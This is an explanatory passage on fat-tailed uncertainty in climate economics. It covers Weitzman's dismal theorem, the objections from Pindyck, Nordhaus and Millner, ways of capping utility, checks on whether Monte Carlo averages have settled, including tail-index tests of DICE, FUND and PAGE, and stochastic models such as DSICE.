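Pindyck's comparison uses two distributions for warming, a Pareto with tail index 4/3 and an exponential with a mean of 2°C. In a model with no growth or discounting, suppose warming of T reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T). With η = 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)², and its expected value is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. If society can move a share of present consumption into the future with certainty, the best share is about 29% under the Pareto and about 32% under the exponential.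 The share is slightly lower under the Pareto, despite the infinite expected marginal utility, because most of the probability lies at low warming and a modest guaranteed amount of future consumption is enough to protect against the extremes.

Total willingness to pay to prevent warming is also finite in this example. Utility is −(1 + T), so its expected value is −4 under the Pareto and −3 under the exponential. To eliminate all warming, society would give up at most 75% of consumption in the first case and 67% in the second. Pindyck reads the infinite expected marginal utility as a willingness to spend all of GDP on even a small reduction in warming, which does not follow here. It would follow under the Pareto at η = 3, where expected utility is infinitely negative. Under the exponential at η = 3, society would give up at most 72%.

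Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects similarly that the theorem does not include policy. Expected welfare may be extremely sensitive to the tail even when the comparison between policies is not. For instance, if no affordable program could stop the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes should not affect the choice among programs.

Millner accepts the mathematics of this objection but doubts the guaranteed transfer. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that some chance of catastrophe remains under a wide range of policies. Spending on emission cuts changes the distribution of future consumption and does not put a floor under it. The question is then how the density exponent g responds to spending, and there are three possibilities:

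- g passes the test at every level of spending, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.
- g passes only above some level of spending. The best policy must then spend at least that much.
- g fails at every level. Expected utility is minus infinity whatever society does, and the model cannot rank policies.

Roe and Baker's formula points to the third case. Cutting emissions reduces the warming at each value of climate sensitivity, but the tail index stays at 1 unless policy eliminates the extra warming effect entirely. An analyst could cut off the distribution at a very high temperature, find the best policy, and then repeat this with higher and higher cutoffs. Millner shows that if the best policies converge, they converge to spending everything on abatement. Few would accept that advice, and this result moves the dispute from the pricing of small transfers to the tails and the utility function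 that produce it.

### Whether the tails are fat enough

Weitzman's prior has a principled defense. If conclusions should not depend on the units of measurement, a prior that expresses ignorance about s must be a power of s. The physicist E. T. Jaynes strengthened this argument by showing that a fuller set of symmetries leaves only 1/s. Millner sees no reason why such symmetries should apply to the growth of world consumption. They are easier to defend for repeated measurements of a length, where the choice of feet or meters should not matter.

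A prior with a thinner tail does not always make the expected value finite. Millner mentions an exponential prior for s as one alternative, and describes the resulting distribution of growth as thin-tailed. But when growth is normally distributed and η = 2, uncertainty multiplies E[M] by e^(2s²). That factor grows faster than an exponential prior shrinks, so the expectation is still infinite. To make it finite, the prior must fall fast enough to offset e^(2s²), or must rule out values of s above some maximum.

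Nordhaus argues that physical evidence sets such a maximum in the climate case. In 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. Each affects the other, so a regression of temperature on carbon dioxide overstates the effect of the gas. Adjusted for stronger warming near the poles, the estimate is about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus therefore treats it as an upper bound and would cut off the distribution at around 12°C. The bound depends on feedbacks in a much warmer world resembling those of the ice ages and the mild periods between them.

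Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about how much probability belongs in the tail. Weitzman starts from 22 published studies of climate sensitivity, whose 95th percentiles average about 7°C, and then allows for carbon released from warming soils. In Roe and Baker's formula, a sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a feedback of 0.83. Adding 0.067 for the released carbon raises the sensitivity from 7°C to 11.5°C, or from 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounds the results to a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C. Nordhaus objects that averaging percentiles is right only if all the studies used the same data. To the extent that the studies are independent, combining them should give a narrower distribution than a typical study. This is a sound criticism of the 5% and 1% figures, which Weitzman calls crude guesses, but it does not affect the theorem.

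Time also limits warming. The oceans take longer to warm if climate sensitivity is high, and Millner uses a simple formula for warming t years after carbon dioxide doubles:

T(t) = S · [1 − exp(−K√t / S)]

Here S is climate sensitivity and K is a constant. As S increases without limit, warming by time t approaches K√t but never exceeds it. If K√t is 3°C at some date, a sensitivity of 3°C has produced 1.9°C of warming by then, and a sensitivity of 10°C has produced 2.6°C. A fat tail for eventual warming therefore need not mean a fat tail for warming at any particular date.

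Millner does not think this settles the matter, because consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature. Standard damage functions always leave something to consume, even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some temperature, the limit K√t eventually passes that temperature, because it grows without bound. From then on there is some probability of zero consumption, which makes expected utility infinitely negative when η is 1 or more. Discounting does not help, since a positive weight times an infinite loss is still infinite.

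For consumption there is some direct evidence, from past economic collapses. Nordhaus measures falls in national output per person since 1950, along with a second set of consumption disasters, and estimates tail indices between about 2.3 and 4.5 for the ratio of peak to trough. Expected marginal utility is finite if η is below the index, so these estimates allow the usual value of 2. (Nordhaus puts the threshold one higher, having used a density exponent in the formula and a tail index in the estimates.)

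### Capping marginal utility

Pindyck objects to letting marginal utility become infinite as consumption approaches zero. Zero consumption usually means death, and a unit of consumption should be worth a great deal to someone near death, but an infinite value makes little sense. Marginal utility might instead approach the value that people place on a life, or some multiple of it. If marginal utility has a maximum, its expected value is finite under every probability distribution.

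If marginal utility is (1 + T)² up to a temperature T* and constant above it, its expected value under the Pareto distribution is 3(1 + T*)^(2/3) − 2.

| Temperature at which marginal utility stops rising | Consumption at that temperature | Expected marginal utility, Pareto | Expected marginal utility, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 7.91 | 10.37 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.84 | 12.65 |
| 15°C | 6% | 17.05 | 12.96 |
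| 50°C | 2% | 39.26 | 13.00 |
| No cap | – | infinite | 13 |

For caps up to nearly 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher value and so the stronger case for a small reduction in risk. The scale of the distribution can matter more than its tail. If the exponential has the same 3°C mean as the Pareto, it gives the higher value for any cap below about 26°C. Pindyck concludes that knowing only whether a tail is fat or thin gives little guidance for policy.

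Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replied that infinity was a "side show" and that the real problem was the lack of robustness. Limiting utility or cutting off the distribution makes the expected value finite, but the answer then depends on the limit or cutoff, about which economists know very little.

The table supports both of them. Moving the cap from 10°C to 50°C changes the thin-tailed exponential result by less than 3% but triples the fat-tailed Pareto result. Under a fat tail, the cap is therefore among the most important inputs, and it rests on a judgment about how much a unit of consumption is worth to people who have lost between 91% and 98% of theirs. Pindyck is right that the answer is finite and need not exceed the thin-tailed one. But the choice of cap is hard to defend, and Pindyck's own variations make it harder.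 If marginal utility triples at the cap, to represent mass death, the Pareto result for a cap at 10°C rises from 12.8 to 22.7, while the exponential result rises only to 14.3.

### Putting a value on civilization

Weitzman's 2009 paper had already proposed a way to choose the limit. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. For example, if people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, the value is $10 million. One could value avoiding the end of civilization the same way, with a parameter V for how much society would pay, in multiples of its consumption, per unit reduction in the probability of that outcome.

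The parameter V implies a level of consumption D at which society counts as dead and utility is set to zero. With η = 2, D is 1/(1 + V) of present consumption. If V is 100, roughly the ratio of the value of an individual life to yearly consumption, D is about 1% of present consumption. If V is 1,000, D is about 0.1%. A simulation would therefore have to include losses as large as 99% or more before the rest of the tail could safely be ignored.

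For a catastrophe with probability q that ends civilization, the share of consumption society would give up to avoid it is then

qV / (1 + qV)

In Weitzman's example, q = 0.005 and V = 1,000, so the share is 83%. With the same q, the share is 33% if V = 100 and 98% if V = 10,000. The formula gives a finite answer each time, but nobody has a way to measure V. In these terms, the theorem is formally that E[M] grows without limit as V does, for any n and k.

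In the later paper, Weitzman makes a rougher calculation from a value of life of $10 million, which is 200 times an average American income of $50,000, and a 1-in-20 chance that warming eventually exceeds 10°C and ends humanity. Multiplying 200 by 1/20 gives ten years' income per person. Weitzman lists reasons to go lower, such as the centuries of delay, and reasons to go higher, such as the loss of everyone instead of one person, and offers the figure mainly to show how hard the upper limit is to determine. The figure is more than a person could pay out of one year's income because the method applies a price for tiny changes in risk to a large change. The formula above, with q = 0.05 and V = 200, gives 91% of consumption.

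### Other utility functions

A more systematic remedy is to choose a utility function that keeps expected utility finite. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that expected utility can rank all gambles only if utility is bounded. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, for gambles with a finite expected payoff, a concave, increasing utility function need only be bounded below. Power utility meets Arrow's condition only when η is below 1, and its marginal utility at zero is infinite for every positive η.

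Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, derive the corresponding condition for the stochastic discount factor. They assume that as consumption rises, relative risk aversion does not fall and absolute risk aversion, which is relative risk aversion divided by consumption, does not rise. E[M] is then finite under every distribution if and only if the integral of absolute risk aversion from zero to some positive level of consumption is finite. That integral is the logarithm of the ratio of marginal utility at zero to marginal utility at that positive level. The condition is therefore equivalent to finite marginal utility at zero, which Pindyck's cap imposes directly.

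They then test such functions in a two-period version of a simplified DICE model. One is a "Pareto utility" function, which behaves like power utility at ordinary levels of consumption but is bounded at both ends. Switching the shocks from a normal distribution to a fat-tailed Student-t barely affects the best policy. With no uncertainty, the best share of emissions to cut in the first decade is 9.2%. Under both distributions, it falls to 9.1% with moderate uncertainty and 8.6% with high uncertainty. Investment is about a quarter higher with high uncertainty than with none, because a larger capital stock protects against a bad second period.

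This is good evidence that a fat tail need not make a model's recommended policies unstable, but weaker evidence about climate catastrophe. The shock in the model multiplies output by a random factor whose spread does not depend on temperature, so cutting emissions cannot make extreme losses less likely. The calibration also limits how much those losses matter. With the values Ikefuji and colleagues chose, marginal utility at zero consumption is about 56 times its level at normal consumption. They argue that experts and policymakers can settle such values by adjusting the inputs until the implied policies look acceptable, but to settle this one they would have to judge outcomes at zero consumption, which none of them has experienced.

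Millner proposes a smooth alternative in which marginal utility is proportional to (ν + c/η)^(−η). This is power utility when ν is zero. Any positive ν makes marginal utility finite at zero consumption. With η = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution for the logarithm of consumption, E[M] changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1. It changes little for larger ν, so Millner suggests that values above 1 might be a good choice.

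However, the values of ν that give this stability are less realistic. At ν = 1, marginal utility at zero consumption is only 2.4 times its present level, so an extra loaf of bread would be worth only 2.4 times as much to a starving society as to ours. Relative risk aversion at present consumption is 0.8, well below the values of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reports from macroeconomics and finance. An analyst who wants both ordinary risk aversion today and a strong aversion to destitution has to use a small ν, and E[M] is most sensitive to ν when ν is small.

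Society's total utility may be unbounded even if each person's utility is bounded. In one version of Millner's example, each person has utility −(0.1 + c)^(−φ), where c is consumption relative to its present level and φ differs from person to person. Everyone's utility is finite even at zero consumption. But if φ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, total utility is minus infinity whenever consumption is below 27% of its present level, because of the few people with extremely high φ. The example makes the strong assumption that risk aversion has no upper limit across the population. Still, it weakens Nordhaus's argument from the small sums society spends on asteroid defense, since a few officials or survey respondents are unlikely to include the most risk-averse people.

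### Counting the people who are alive

All these calculations let consumption per person fall toward zero without accounting for how many people would survive. Millner calls this absurd, because a collapse in consumption on that scale would kill most or all of the population. Weitzman's setup makes sense only if welfare is the average utility of the people alive. Under that rule, a world with a few destitute survivors is as bad as one with billions of equally destitute people. The rule can also treat adding a person whose life is not worth living as an improvement, if everyone else is even worse off.

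The usual alternative is to add up utility over all people. DICE does this, but its population follows a fixed path, so a collapse in consumption leaves the number of people unchanged. Total utility also leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, thriving one.

Millner favors a welfare function that subtracts a constant, called the critical level, from each person's utility before summing. A new life then improves the world only if its utility exceeds the critical level. With N people and average utility Ū, welfare is N(Ū − critical level).

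The convergence test changes if population N falls with consumption. Suppose that near zero consumption, population is proportional to c^θ and utility to −c^(1−η). Their product stays finite as c approaches zero if θ is at least η − 1, and expected welfare is then finite however fat the tail. With η = 2, it is enough for population to fall in proportion to consumption per person. Millner thinks population would fall much faster, but notes that only a bounded utility function guarantees a finite answer. The welfare loss from extinction is then finite and equals the welfare that the missing people would have had. Its size depends on the critical level, which Millner regards as an ethical choice for public debate.

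## Simulating the average and telling whether it has settled

Integrated assessment models have too many uncertain inputs for anyone to work out an expected value with a formula. FUND has almost 900, and Hope gives probability distributions to more than 100 inputs in PAGE. Modelers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Draw a value for every uncertain input from its distribution.
2. Run the model with those values and record the result, such as the social cost of carbon.
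3. Repeat many times with fresh draws.
4. Average the results.

If the true mean is finite, the law of large numbers guarantees that the average converges to it, however many inputs the model has, but the law does not specify how many runs this takes. If the true mean is infinite, the average of any sample is still finite, but it tends to grow as the modeler adds runs. At a tail index of 0.62, for example, ten times as many runs typically make the average about four times as large.

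### How fast the average settles

With a finite variance, the typical error of an average of n runs is the standard deviation divided by √n, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. With a tail index α between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the largest results control the error. The largest of n results is roughly proportional to n^(1/α), and it enters the average divided by n. The error therefore shrinks only as

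n^(−(1 − 1/α))

and halving it takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as many runs.

| Tail index | Increase in runs needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times |
| 4/3 | 16 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times |

Pindyck's Pareto distribution for warming has an index of 4/3 and a mean of 3°C. In 1,000 draws, the largest is typically about 234°C, which is already physically absurd, and values above that account for 22% of the true mean. In 100,000 draws, the largest is typically about 7,400°C, and values above that still account for 7%. One time in 20, the largest of the 100,000 draws exceeds 52,000°C and adds more than half a degree to the average by itself.

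Most samples miss the rare extremes and so give an average that is too low. For a distribution with a fat upper tail and a tail index α between 1 and 2, the chance that the sample average exceeds the true mean approaches 1 − 1/α as the sample grows, which is one in three at α = 1.5 and one in eleven at α = 1.1.

These are results for large samples, and small ones can behave worse. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures how the average settles from the first draw onward. By this measure, averaging 100 draws cuts the typical error of a single draw to 10% for a normal distribution, 15% for a Pareto with an index of 3, and 29% for a Pareto with an index of 1.5. (Taleb's conversion into sample sizes exaggerates the difference. It gives 120 draws from a Student-t with an index of 3 as the equivalent of 30 normal draws, but Taleb's own measure implies about 45.)

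Changing how the sample is averaged cannot improve on the slow rate in general. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys proofs that compare two distributions differing only in a rare, very large outcome. If the sample contains no such outcome, no method can distinguish the two.

Some methods reduce the chance of a very large error. The median-of-means method splits the runs into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so one extreme run can distort only one group's average. It requires no knowledge of the tail index (*Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, 2026). But when harm has a fat upper tail, most group averages lie below the true mean, so their median tends to as well.

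How quickly the average settles also depends on what is averaged. The US Interagency Working Group discounted the dollar damages in each run at a fixed rate and averaged the results. Dietz (2011), in *The treatment of risk and uncertainty*, argues for calculating welfare in each run and averaging that, so that losses count for more in runs where people are poor. A few runs with very low consumption can dominate this average. Nordhaus's tail indices for past collapses in consumption are as low as about 2.3. At that value, with η = 2, marginal utility has a tail index of 1.15, and halving the error takes about 200 times as many runs.

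### Warning signs in the output

The simplest way to check whether a simulated average has settled is to plot the running mean, which is the average of the first run, the first two, the first three, and so on. The curve flattens early if the tail is thin, but if the tail is fat it drifts down through long stretches of ordinary runs and jumps when there is an extreme one.

Anthoff and Tol (2010), in *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk*, ran FUND 10,000 times and found that mean welfare was still drifting after 9,000 runs. They applied a time-series test whose null hypothesis is that the mean does not settle, and could not reject it (p = 0.104). They concluded that the expectation exists "only by virtue of the finite number of runs". The evidence is weaker than this conclusion, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not establish it. The test is also meant for series whose shocks stay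 about the same size, whereas the nth run moves the running mean by only 1/n of the gap between its result and the previous mean. Anthoff and Tol later acknowledged that the test had been designed for another purpose.

A second check is to measure how much of the average comes from the top 1% of runs. The share is 6% in Pindyck's exponential distribution for warming, 42% in the Pareto, and about 21% in Hope's runs of PAGE. If the variance is infinite, this share is unstable, so a modeler should also split the runs into batches and compare the batch averages.

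The standard error that software prints beside the mean is not a reliable check on whether the mean has settled. It uses the sample standard deviation, which is always finite, even when the variance of the underlying distribution is infinite.

### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator measures the tail index directly. For a Pareto tail, the logarithm of a result divided by the threshold has an average of 1/α. The estimator therefore takes the k largest results, uses the next largest as the threshold, averages the logarithms and inverts:

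1/α̂ = average of ln(result / threshold) over the k largest results

Suppose the five largest results are $500, $220, $150, $120 and $100. With $100 as the threshold, the four logarithms are 1.61, 0.79, 0.41 and 0.18. They average 0.75, so the estimated index is 1.3. The standard error is about 0.7, so four results are too few to show whether the mean is finite.

Too large a k biases the estimate, as *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) explains, so analysts usually plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch.

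The estimator also returns a positive number whether or not the tail follows a power law. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) shows this with a lognormal distribution, which has no finite tail index. For a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the top 1% of a very large sample gives an estimate of about 1.5, and the top 0.01% gives about 2.1. The first estimate would imply that the variance is infinite, but it is finite. Conversely, in simulations reported in *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, the estimates are too high when the true index is just below 2, so an estimate above 2 does not prove that the variance is finite.

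### Anthoff and Tol's test of three climate models

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) ran DICE, FUND and PAGE 100,000 times each and estimated the tail index of the social cost of carbon. They restate Weitzman's dismal theorem as the claim that the expected social cost of carbon is infinite, which would hold if the index were below 1. They call a tail "thin" if its index is 2 or more, a broader definition than usual because it includes power laws with finite variance.

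They used six estimators: the Hill estimator, two close variants that correct it for small samples, a moment estimator, a regression of the log results on their log ranks, and a fitted generalized Pareto distribution. They applied each to tails ranging from the 10 largest results to the largest 10%, then extrapolated to a tail of zero size to remove the effect of k.

The table gives their estimates with η = 1 or with a constant discount rate. The pure rate of time preference is the rate at which a model discounts future welfare only because it comes later. The results for FUND and PAGE use equity weights, which give a dollar of damage more weight in poorer regions. For the generalized Pareto, the table inverts the shape parameter that Anthoff and Tol report.

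| Discounting | DICE, Hill | PAGE, Hill | FUND, Hill | FUND, rank regression | FUND, generalized Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time preference 0.1% | 6.6 | 3.6 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Time preference 1% | 9.0 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Time preference 3% | 17.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| Constant rate 2.5% | 16.1 | 3.5 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Constant rate 3% | 17.3 | 3.6 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
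| Constant rate 5% | 23.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

DICE and PAGE have thin tails at every discount rate. The moment and generalized Pareto estimators are unstable for both models, which is itself a sign of a thin tail. In FUND, the tail index falls below 1 at low discount rates, because low rates give more weight to the distant future, where warming is greatest and least certain. At a time preference of 1%, FUND's estimates are below 1 in the extreme tail but rise above 1 when the sample includes more than the top 0.5% of runs. Removing the equity weights raises the Hill estimate from 0.62 to 1.00.

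The models differ in how they apply damage. DICE multiplies output by a fraction, so some output always remains. FUND subtracts damage from consumption, which can therefore approach zero. PAGE also subtracts damage, but its inputs have upper limits.

At a time preference of 1%, FUND has a mean of $16 per ton of carbon and a standard deviation of $101. The usual formula gives a standard error of 101/√100,000, or $0.32, so the mean appears accurate to about 2%. If the tail index is really 0.62, the true mean is infinite and this standard error is meaningless.

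Anthoff and Tol conclude that the discount rates in recent official US estimates do not produce the problematic kind of tail. Their Hill estimates support this, but at 2.5% and 3% the rank regression and the generalized Pareto fit both put FUND's index below 1. Even the Hill estimates imply that the simulated average is very unstable. At an index of 1.27, halving the error takes about 26 times as many runs, and at 1.03 it takes billions of times as many.

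### The spread of published estimates

Anthoff and Tol also applied the test to 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. The Hill estimate of the tail index is 1.23, with a standard error of 0.34. Giving more weight to the estimates that each paper's authors preferred lowers it to 1.08, and also weighting by paper quality raises it to 1.22. The variance therefore looks infinite, and the mean may be too. The average also depends heavily on the weights. Among estimates with a time preference of 1%, the mean is $983 per ton of carbon without weights, $39 with the authors' weights, and $82 with quality weights as well.

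The working paper states that the published estimates "cannot reject" the dismal theorem. The abstract of the journal version, *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022), makes the stronger claim that the estimates offer it "qualified support". The working paper's figures justify only the weaker claim. All of its central estimates are at or above 1, and without weights the moment estimator gives 1.32 with a standard error of 0.09, which counts against an infinite mean.

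It is also unclear what this index measures. Published estimates are not independent draws from one distribution, since many come from the same few models run with different discount rates. Tol (2021) observes in *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have not changed over time* that these estimates are not data in the conventional sense. A fat tail among the estimates shows that economists have made some very different assumptions, not that the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide has an infinite expected value.

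### Thin tails that come from capped inputs

PAGE draws its uncertain inputs from triangular distributions, which have a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. If every input has a maximum and the model's equations do not divide by something that can reach zero, the output also has a maximum, so its tail must be thin whatever the real climate is like. The index of about 3.5 for PAGE describes how probabilities fall as the output approaches that maximum.

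Roe and Baker's formula for climate sensitivity, S = 1.2/(1 − f), shows how capping an input can hide a fat tail. Replacing their normal distribution for the feedback f with a triangular one from 0.35 to 0.95 keeps the same mean and nearly the same standard deviation. The chance that S exceeds 10°C falls only slightly, from 3.5% to 2.7%, but the chance that it exceeds 24°C falls from 0.7% to exactly zero, because f cannot pass 0.95. A tail test on the second model would find a thin tail because the modeler capped f.

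The damage function can have a similar effect. Dietz criticizes DICE for how slowly its losses rise with warming. With such a function, even a fat-tailed distribution for warming produces few extreme losses.

Varying the input tails shows how much they affect the mean. In *A tale of tails*, Pycroft, Vergano and colleagues (2011) ran a probabilistic climate model with thin, intermediate and fat tails for climate sensitivity. The mean social cost of carbon rose by between 29% and 85%, depending on the tail. Similar changes to the damage exponent alone changed it by between −7% and +12%.

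Anthoff and Tol did not build a catastrophe into FUND, so they regard its fat tail as a result of the model rather than an assumption. But the tail depends on the input distributions, many of which are expert guesses, and on the assumption that most inputs are independent. Under that assumption, some extreme runs may combine values that could never occur together.

### Drawing more often from the tail

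In ordinary simulation, nearly all runs produce ordinary outcomes. Importance sampling draws extreme inputs more often than the modeler expects them to occur, then gives those runs less weight. If p is the density the modeler believes the inputs follow and g is the density used to draw them, each run has weight p/g.

For Pindyck's Pareto distribution, one could draw temperatures from a much fatter Pareto with P(T > t) = (1 + t)^(−1/3). The weight is 4/(1 + t), so each draw of t contributes 4t/(1 + t), which is always below 4, to the average. The expected value is still 3, but the variance is now finite. With 1,000 draws the standard error is 0.04, or about 1%, which is far better than 100,000 ordinary draws would usually achieve. The model must produce sensible results at extreme inputs, because a tenth of these draws exceed 999°C. The method also can't help if the true mean is infinite,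 because the weights leave the expected value unchanged.

A poor choice of g can make the estimates worse. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, drew from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/3 to represent one with a mean of 1. Both distributions have thin tails, but the weights have a tail index of 1.5, and the estimates still jumped after 100,000 draws. As a remedy, they fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights and replace those weights with smoother values from the fit, which introduces a little bias. They also use the fit as a warning, because in their simulations the results became unreliable when the estimated tail index of the weights fell below about 1.4. They recommend the same check on the product of weight and result. In a model like FUND, the modeler must also work out which of the 900 inputs to draw more often,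 and an extreme result may require unusual values of several inputs at once.

### What to report

The mean should be reported with the median and several quantiles. As Tol points out, a mean plus or minus one standard deviation is misleading here because the distribution is lopsided, so the usual percentages do not apply. Quantiles are also much easier to estimate. With 100,000 draws from Pindyck's Pareto distribution, the median is 0.68°C with a standard error of 0.004, and the 99th percentile is 30.6°C with a standard error of 0.75. Both errors shrink at the usual 1/√n rate, and would even if the mean were infinite.

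Quantiles cannot replace the mean in a cost-benefit calculation because they don't show how bad the worst cases are. The shares of the mean that come from the top 1% of runs and from the single largest run provide some of this information. The modeler should also list the inputs that produced the largest results, so that readers can judge whether those combinations are possible. For each input, the modeler should state the upper limit and how the mean changes when that limit moves.

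Anthoff and Tol want modelers to test the tail routinely before anyone uses the results for policy, and they advise policymakers not to use a mean if the test indicates that it does not exist. In that case, modelers can still report the average up to each of several stated cutoffs, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on the cutoff.

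## Putting economic shocks and tipping points into the model

In a Monte Carlo simulation of DICE, FUND or PAGE, only the inputs are random. Once the computer has drawn them, the economy follows a fixed course to the end of the run. But governments set policy before they know how fast the economy will grow or whether an ice sheet will collapse, and they revise it afterwards. In a stochastic model, shocks arrive during the run, and the solution shows how a planner should respond to them.

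### Why averaging many runs can give the wrong policy

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would cost 100, and protection against it costs 5. If a model finds the best policy separately for each run, the planner buys protection only in the 10% of runs where the disaster happens, so average spending is 0.5. A real planner, who cannot know in advance whether the disaster will happen, would compare 5 with the expected loss of 10 and always buy protection. If protection cost 20, average spending in the model would be 2, but the real planner would buy none.

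When policy follows a fixed path, an average over runs can still give the right expected damage. It cannot show which policy is best, or how saving and emission cuts should change after a bad decade. For that, modelers work backward in time:

1. Assign a value to every state the world could be in at the final date. A state records the amount of capital, the carbon in the air, the temperature and so on.
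2. Move back one year. For each state, find the consumption and emission cuts that give the best total of this year's welfare and the expected value of next year's state.
3. Repeat until the first year.

This gives a rule for every situation instead of a single path. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017) presents a leading example, DSICE (Dynamic Stochastic Integration of Climate and the Economy), which is built from the 2007 version of DICE. DSICE covers 600 years in yearly steps and has nine state variables. Its largest case required 366 billion small optimizations, which a supercomputer with 110,688 processor cores finished in under eight hours.

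### Yearly noise and persistent shocks

The long-run effect of random growth depends mainly on how long each shock lasts. If the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed with variance σ², mean consumption equals the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2).

Suppose each year brings an independent shock to growth with a standard deviation of 3%. The variances add up, so after 200 years the variance is 200 × 0.03² = 0.18, and the mean is 9% above the median. Now suppose instead that growth is steady but its rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. That is only a third of the size of the yearly shock, but the error is the same every year, so the standard deviation after 200 years is 200 × 0.01 = 2, the variance is 4, and the mean is 7.4 times the median. Doubling the horizon doubles the variance from yearly shocks but quadruples the variance from the uncertain growth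 rate.

DSICE uses a growth process that lies between these two cases. The economists Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron proposed it in 2004 to explain stock returns. On top of DICE's steady trend, productivity changes each year as follows:

change in log productivity = x + 0.035·ε

next year's x = 0.775·x + 0.008·ν

Here ε and ν are independent shocks with a standard deviation of 1, and x is a temporary change in the growth rate. A typical ε moves productivity once, by 3.5%. A typical ν moves the growth rate by 0.8 percentage points, but 77.5% of that change remains the next year and 60% the year after. Over time, these changes add up to a total effect on productivity of 0.8/(1 − 0.775), or 3.6%. So ν contributes slightly more than ε to long-run uncertainty, even though its initial effect is less than a quarter as large. With normal shocks, the two together would put mean productivity after 200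 years about 28% above its median.

Cai and colleagues chose the three numbers so that consumption in the model fluctuates like US consumption in the historical record. DSICE allows 91 levels of productivity and 19 values of x in each year, rather than using normal shocks directly, so every expectation is finite. Normal shocks have no upper or lower limit, which makes it hard to prove that expected utility exists and could let very unlikely extremes determine the social cost of carbon, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. DSICE also treats the size of the shocks as known, whereas the fat tail in the dismal theorem comes from not knowing it. The results therefore show how moderate risks affect the social cost of carbon, but do not settle the dispute over extreme tails.

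### Epstein-Zin preferences

In the standard utility function, η governs both aversion to risk and comparisons between richer and poorer generations. Investors in the stock market seem to dislike risk far more than they dislike differences in consumption between years, which a single number cannot express. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed a function in 1989 that uses two. For one person with consumption c, welfare from year t onward is

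U(t) = [(1 − β)·c^(1 − 1/ψ) + β·R^(1 − 1/ψ)]^(1/(1 − 1/ψ))

R = (E[U(t+1)^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

R is the certain level of future welfare that the person would accept in place of the uncertain one, β is the weight on the future, and γ is risk aversion. The intertemporal elasticity of substitution, ψ, measures willingness to shift consumption between dates. If γ = 1/ψ, the function ranks outcomes as the standard one does with η = γ.

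The DSICE benchmark sets risk aversion, γ, at 10 and ψ at 1.5. A household with γ = 10 is very cautious and would value an even chance of $50,000 or $150,000 the same as a sure $54,000, compared with $75,000 if γ were 2. Cai and colleagues list estimates of γ from the finance literature that run from about 3 to 11, with several near 10. Applying these estimates to climate policy requires the further assumption that society should treat risks to future centuries as investors treat risks to their own portfolios. With ψ = 1.5, the value of an extra unit of consumption falls by 37% when consumption doubles over time, compared with 75% in the 2007 version of DICE, where ψ is 0.5. Damage to richer future generations therefore counts for much more in DSICE.

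### Growth risk alone

The table gives the social cost of carbon in 2005 when growth is the only risk, in dollars per ton of carbon. (A ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so $61 per ton of carbon is about $17 per ton of carbon dioxide.)

| ψ | No risk | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 39 | 49 | 60 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 94 | 86 | 71 | 61 | 57 |
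| 2.0 | 111 | 99 | 76 | 62 | 57 |

More risk aversion raises the social cost of carbon in the first row and lowers it in the others. A very risk-averse planner acts much as if growth will be slow. Suppose future consumption turns out half as large as expected. Damage is proportional to output, so it halves too. Because people are poorer, each unit of damage matters four times as much if ψ is 0.5, but only 1.6 times as much if ψ is 1.5. The total value of the damage therefore doubles in the first case and falls by a fifth in the second. By this simple argument, the effect of risk aversion changes sign at ψ = 1. In DSICE, where saving and emissions also respond, it changes sign somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9.

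The choice of baseline can therefore reverse the apparent effect of growth risk. In an earlier version of the same work, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) described the benchmark of $61 as 65% higher than the value without productivity shocks. But that value, $37, was also calculated with a different ψ. With ψ at 1.5 throughout, growth risk lowers the social cost of carbon from $94 to $61. This is partly because the planner builds up capital to prepare for slow growth, raising investment in 2005 from 28% to 32% of output.

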